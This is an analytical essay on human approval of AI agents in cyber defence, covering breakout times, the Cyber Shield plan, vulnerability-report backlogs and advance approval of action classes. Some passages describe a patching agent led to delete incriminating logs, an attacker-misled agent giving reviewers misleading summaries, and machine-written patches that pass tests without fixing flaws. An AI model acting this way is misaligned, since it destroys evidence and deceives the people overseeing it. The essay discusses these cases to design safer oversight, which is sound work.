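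Heaton (2026), in *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers*, an opinion piece from an advisory firm, repeats the NCSC's examples of political problems. They include finding the budget to replace an old server, persuading whoever runs the systems to allow time for patching, and getting a firewall change approved when nobody is certain what it might break. Heaton concludes that a director can get a change approved in an afternoon, which no product can do. His firm sells this kind of advice, but the point is a good one. Some of the delay that people blame on human approval occurs because nobody present has the authority to approve.

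Chismon suggests judging each use of automation by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility, and starting with low-risk jobs such as summarising threat reports for analysts. Disconnecting one office laptop does well on most of these criteria, because it affects a single machine that someone can reconnect in minutes. Changing the main firewall does badly, because it reaches everyone and its effects are hard to predict.

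He also acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to make autonomous defensive actions safe enough to deploy, so his argument is about the present. His own agency has a stake in changing that situation. The AI Security Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which introduces a joint post by the institute and the NCSC, lists automated mitigation and response among three ways AI could help defenders.

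### How long a defender has

The most widely used measure of an intruder's speed is breakout time, the time between gaining a foothold and reaching another machine or a more powerful account. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), an opinion piece by the researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, takes its figures from CrowdStrike. Breakout in criminal intrusions took 29 minutes on average in 2025, and the fastest took 27 seconds. Attackers have begun to take data out within four minutes.

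The organisation as a whole has 29 minutes to raise the alert, assess it, declare an incident, agree on a response and carry it out, so an analyst can spend only part of that time considering the alert. MalwareTech writes that in many organisations the whole process takes days, because the security team does not control the response and other departments join the discussion. If the response takes 30 minutes, the organisation is too slow for the average intruder even when an AI assesses the alert in a millisecond. Vendors who sell faster triage therefore solve only part of the problem, as do customers who buy an agent but keep the old chain of approvals.

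A few slow intrusions can greatly raise an average, so many intrusions may be much quicker than the 29-minute average. A ten-minute approval could therefore come too late more often than a reader would expect from that figure.

Attacks can be this fast without AI. In 2003, the SQL Slammer worm doubled the number of machines it had infected every 8.5 seconds and reached almost every vulnerable machine in under ten minutes. Nobody could have approved a response for each machine in that time. The breakout times that CrowdStrike reports were also falling before the first mass-market chatbots appeared.

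MalwareTech goes further and claims that attacks automated with AI remain extremely rare. This claim is the weakest part of the piece. CISA's bulletin, described earlier, reports numerous incidents in which attackers used systems built on language models. Martin adds that over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. MalwareTech cites a test in which Claude Mythos Preview took over a simulated, undefended network in only three of ten attempts, but that model dates from April. By December the NCSC was describing *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability* that changes the risk for every organisation.

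The proposed remedy is still sound despite this objection, because it works against any fast intruder. Some alerts are almost never false. For example, ordinary users do not copy password data out of a computer's memory by accident. For such alerts, MalwareTech wants security software to isolate the machine and lock the stolen credentials at once, without involving a person or a language model, since "you can't un-ransom a network". Most security products can already do this. Better still, an organisation can store the credentials where an intruder cannot reach them, so that no approval is needed.

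### When approval becomes a formality

A second objection is to requiring human approval. In *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026), a report from the Black Hat security conference, TechTarget expects companies to run agents by the thousands soon and says that keeping a person in the loop isn't always recommended. In the opinion piece *Autonomous AI Defense*, Aubley (2026) argues that it is time to take AI "off the leash" so that defenders can detect and repair at machine speed.

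Neither the critics nor the officials present measurements of how carefully people review requests. The Five Eyes agencies recommend approval in many places but cite no figures on how often reviewers catch a bad request. The nearest evidence is about alerts. In MalwareTech's experience, organisations that switch on every possible alert overwhelm their analysts with false ones, and the backlog gives intruders the time they need.

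The same thing could happen with approvals. Suppose an intrusion sets off ten requests at once and one analyst spends five minutes on each, the time CrowdStrike assumes for an alert. After 29 minutes the analyst is reading the sixth. The analyst can keep up only by reading less, and nobody would notice from the results. If 99 requests in 100 are sound, a reviewer who approves all of them unread is right 99% of the time. An organisation could check whether its reviewers are reading the requests by mixing in a few it knows to be wrong and counting how many they approve.

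Human approval also depends on what the reviewer sees. In one scenario from ASD's ACSC and its partners, a malicious insider tells a patching agent with broad access to company devices to apply a security patch everywhere and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting logs that might have exposed the insider. The agencies recommend that a person approve any request to delete logs before it is carried out. But if the agent presented both jobs as a single maintenance request, a busy reviewer might well mistake it for a routine patch and approve it. Software should therefore split such requests before anyone reviews them. It should also show the reviewer the original records, since an agent misled by an attacker will write a misleading summary.

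### Cyber Shield

The UK government plans to try automated defence on a national scale. In Cyber Shield, a joint project of the NCSC and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, "red" agents would look for weaknesses and "blue" agents would defend against them, and a person would not necessarily need to intervene. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* reports the agency's reason, which is that work that once took attackers weeks can now take minutes. In November, the NCSC warned in *Cyber chief* that the country faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

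Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* sets out what the NCSC says the project will require:

- agents reliable and explainable enough for users to trust them with significant changes in real time
- agents that can work together securely, under national control or under that of a single organisation
- automated discovery and mitigation of vulnerabilities, beyond what people could handle
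- a way for organisations to share what their agents learn about threats
- automated scans of critical internet addresses
- automated measures at national scale, such as blocking known malicious domains

Scanning and sharing don't change the systems involved, so they raise few questions about approval. The first requirement is much harder. Chismon called it an unsolved problem two months after the NCSC published this list, and the agency has promised a research agenda on it.

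Owners, government bodies or regulators would in effect approve the agents' actions in advance by setting the parameters they work within. teiss' *NCSC unveils AI-powered 'Cyber Shield' initiative for UK cyber defence* similarly describes approved AI processes and tools that organisations could adopt. The published requirements do not establish whose limits apply when they differ, so someone still has to decide. For example, a regulator might want every power company to isolate infected machines within a minute, while one company might object because it knows that a certain old machine controls a turbine.

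Blocking a domain is a useful test case because it does well on some of Chismon's criteria and very badly on another. The effect is fairly predictable and the NCSC could lift the block quickly, but it would reach the whole country. If the domain also served a legitimate business, everyone would lose access to that business's site at once. But national scale also makes individual approval less work overall, because one person who checks a domain for five minutes does so for thousands of organisations, each of which would otherwise have to check it or go without the block. A person could therefore approve each doubtful entry and leave software to distribute the block in stages, as CrowdStrike now does with its updates.

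The critics Computer Weekly quotes work for security companies. They doubt that speed is what organisations lack, though most welcome the project. Michael Adjej of Illumio expects old infrastructure and slow patching to keep the defence from reaching "true machine speed", and he questions whether public bodies can afford it. Michael Jepson of CybaVerse says his firm commonly finds weak passwords, poorly enforced multi-factor authentication and misconfigured systems, many of which an agent looking for software flaws would not report. Pete Luban of AttackIQ agrees about the basics but thinks defenders cannot wait for AI-driven attacks to mature before adapting.

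Kevin Marriott of Immersive asks whether anyone will act on the findings if the government scans the country for vulnerabilities, or whether they will "disappear into the abyss". Open-source maintainers have already had some experience of this.

### Maintainers and the queue of findings

The AIxCC systems found real flaws as well as planted ones, and the real ones had to be reported to the projects' maintainers. Woeste's *Hack to the Future* describes how the organisers tried to limit the burden on those maintainers. The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, a non-profit organisation, hired the firm Ada Logics to reproduce each issue before anyone contacted a project. Ada Logics confirmed all 27 candidates, in projects that included curl and shadowsocks-libev. DARPA and Zhang and colleagues each counted fewer, perhaps because the three counts use different definitions of an issue.

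All 27 findings were reproducible, but some were of no use to the maintainers. Apache POI, the office-document library, warns in its threat model that users should expect any type of exception when it processes a document, so a finding that only produced an exception was not a security flaw by the project's own rules. OSS-Fuzz had already found another issue, but the project had not fixed it. Some projects had fixed flaws before the reports arrived, probably because the teams had sent them new fuzzing harnesses that found the same bugs first.

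A crash therefore proves less to a maintainer than it did to the contest's organisers. The check correctly detected that the program had failed, but only the project's maintainers could judge whether the failure mattered. Woeste suggests that systems compare their findings with a project's documentation before reporting them, a task better suited to a model than to a fuzzer. The organisers also asked the projects for feedback on the process, but Woeste does not report their answers.

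Later results suggest that maintainers take longer to review and confirm a reported vulnerability than to fix it once confirmed. Of the 62 vulnerabilities that FuzzingBrain's team has found since the contest, maintainers have confirmed 43 and fixed 36. Team Atlanta, using OSS-CRS, has found 25 in 16 projects, of which maintainers have fixed nine and confirmed eight more, with repairs under way. In both cases, a little under a third of the reports are unconfirmed (19 of 62 and 8 of 25). If FuzzingBrain's 36 fixes are all among its 43 confirmed flaws, maintainers have repaired 84% of what they confirmed. Some of the unconfirmed reports may be recent or wrong, though.

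Finding flaws no longer holds up repair of well-studied open-source software. In the largest set of figures, maintainers had fixed about 630 (12%) of the 5,087 reports that Anthropic had sent by early November. Even if every search had stopped then, they would have had more than 4,400 reports left to deal with.

Reading one patch for each report would take one person about 34 weeks, and that is a modest part of the job. That person cannot approve the patches, because only a project's own maintainers can accept a change to it. Many maintainers are volunteers, and they also have to test the change, release it and support it afterwards. Companies with paid staff seem to be coping better. Martin reports that software makers issued patches at record rates after the Five Eyes agencies' warning about AI in June, while no comparable rise in attacks had appeared by late September. Someone at every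 customer must then approve the installation of each patch, so Heaton's example of the patching window applies here too.

Human review of patches is slow, but it is easier to justify than human review during an intrusion. A patch for a flaw that nobody is exploiting can usually wait a day. Many machine-written patches also pass their tests without fixing the flaw, so it would be reckless to approve them as a class. Defenders therefore have reason to keep a person reviewing patches, as Google does with CodeMender for now, and to pay for more reviewers.

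### Approving one action or a class of actions

Response to an intrusion cannot wait a day. The organisation can have a person approve each action before the agent takes it, approve a class of actions in advance, or review the result soon after the agent acts.

| Arrangement | What a person still judges | What nobody judges in time |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | Whether this machine, at this moment, should go offline | The other requests in the queue |
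| Approve a class in advance | How much disruption the organisation will accept, and for what | Anything unusual about the case |
| Act, then review | Whether to keep or reverse this action | Whether to cause the first few minutes of disruption |

A rough calculation helps to choose between acting first and waiting. Let p be the probability that the alert is true, L the extra damage an intruder would do while a person decided, and C the harm of isolating a healthy machine until a person reversed it. If the reviewer makes no mistakes, acting first does less harm on average when

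pL > (1 − p)C

For an alert that is true 95% of the time, acting first is better if L is more than about a nineteenth of C. For one that is true 10% of the time, L has to be more than nine times C. This supports following MalwareTech's proposal when a reliable alert concerns an office machine, and Chismon's caution in all other cases. One rule cannot serve a whole hospital, because C is far larger for a computer that runs an infusion pump than for a receptionist's computer, even if the alert is equally reliable on both.

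Approving actions in advance gives people time to debate the rule, consult the departments it affects and test it on past incidents, whereas someone woken at three in the morning may have only an alert and a button. The NCSC suggests that organisations try out autonomous agents in office hours first, when more people can watch, and extend them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. This is prudent, but it delays automatic response for the hours when the fewest people are available to approve actions.

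The main danger of approving a class of actions is that the permission stays in force after circumstances change. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe systems that check an agent's permissions only once, when it starts. An attacker who takes over one of the agent's tools can then use a permission that no longer makes sense. The agencies recommend checking each request afresh and giving delegated powers an expiry date. A policy engine can check a request in microseconds, so software can still examine each action in an approved class against conditions a person chose.

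Chismon wants someone to answer for each action, but a person who approves a rule for a whole class of actions answers for the rule, including its effect on cases they never saw. This is fair only if they had the authority to refuse the rule and can see what the agent has done under it.

For actions too harmful to approve in advance, who approves them matters as much as how much time is allowed. A security analyst looking at an alert from a hospital ward can judge whether the machine is infected, but only the ward staff can tell whether a patient depends on it at that moment. The request should therefore go to both.
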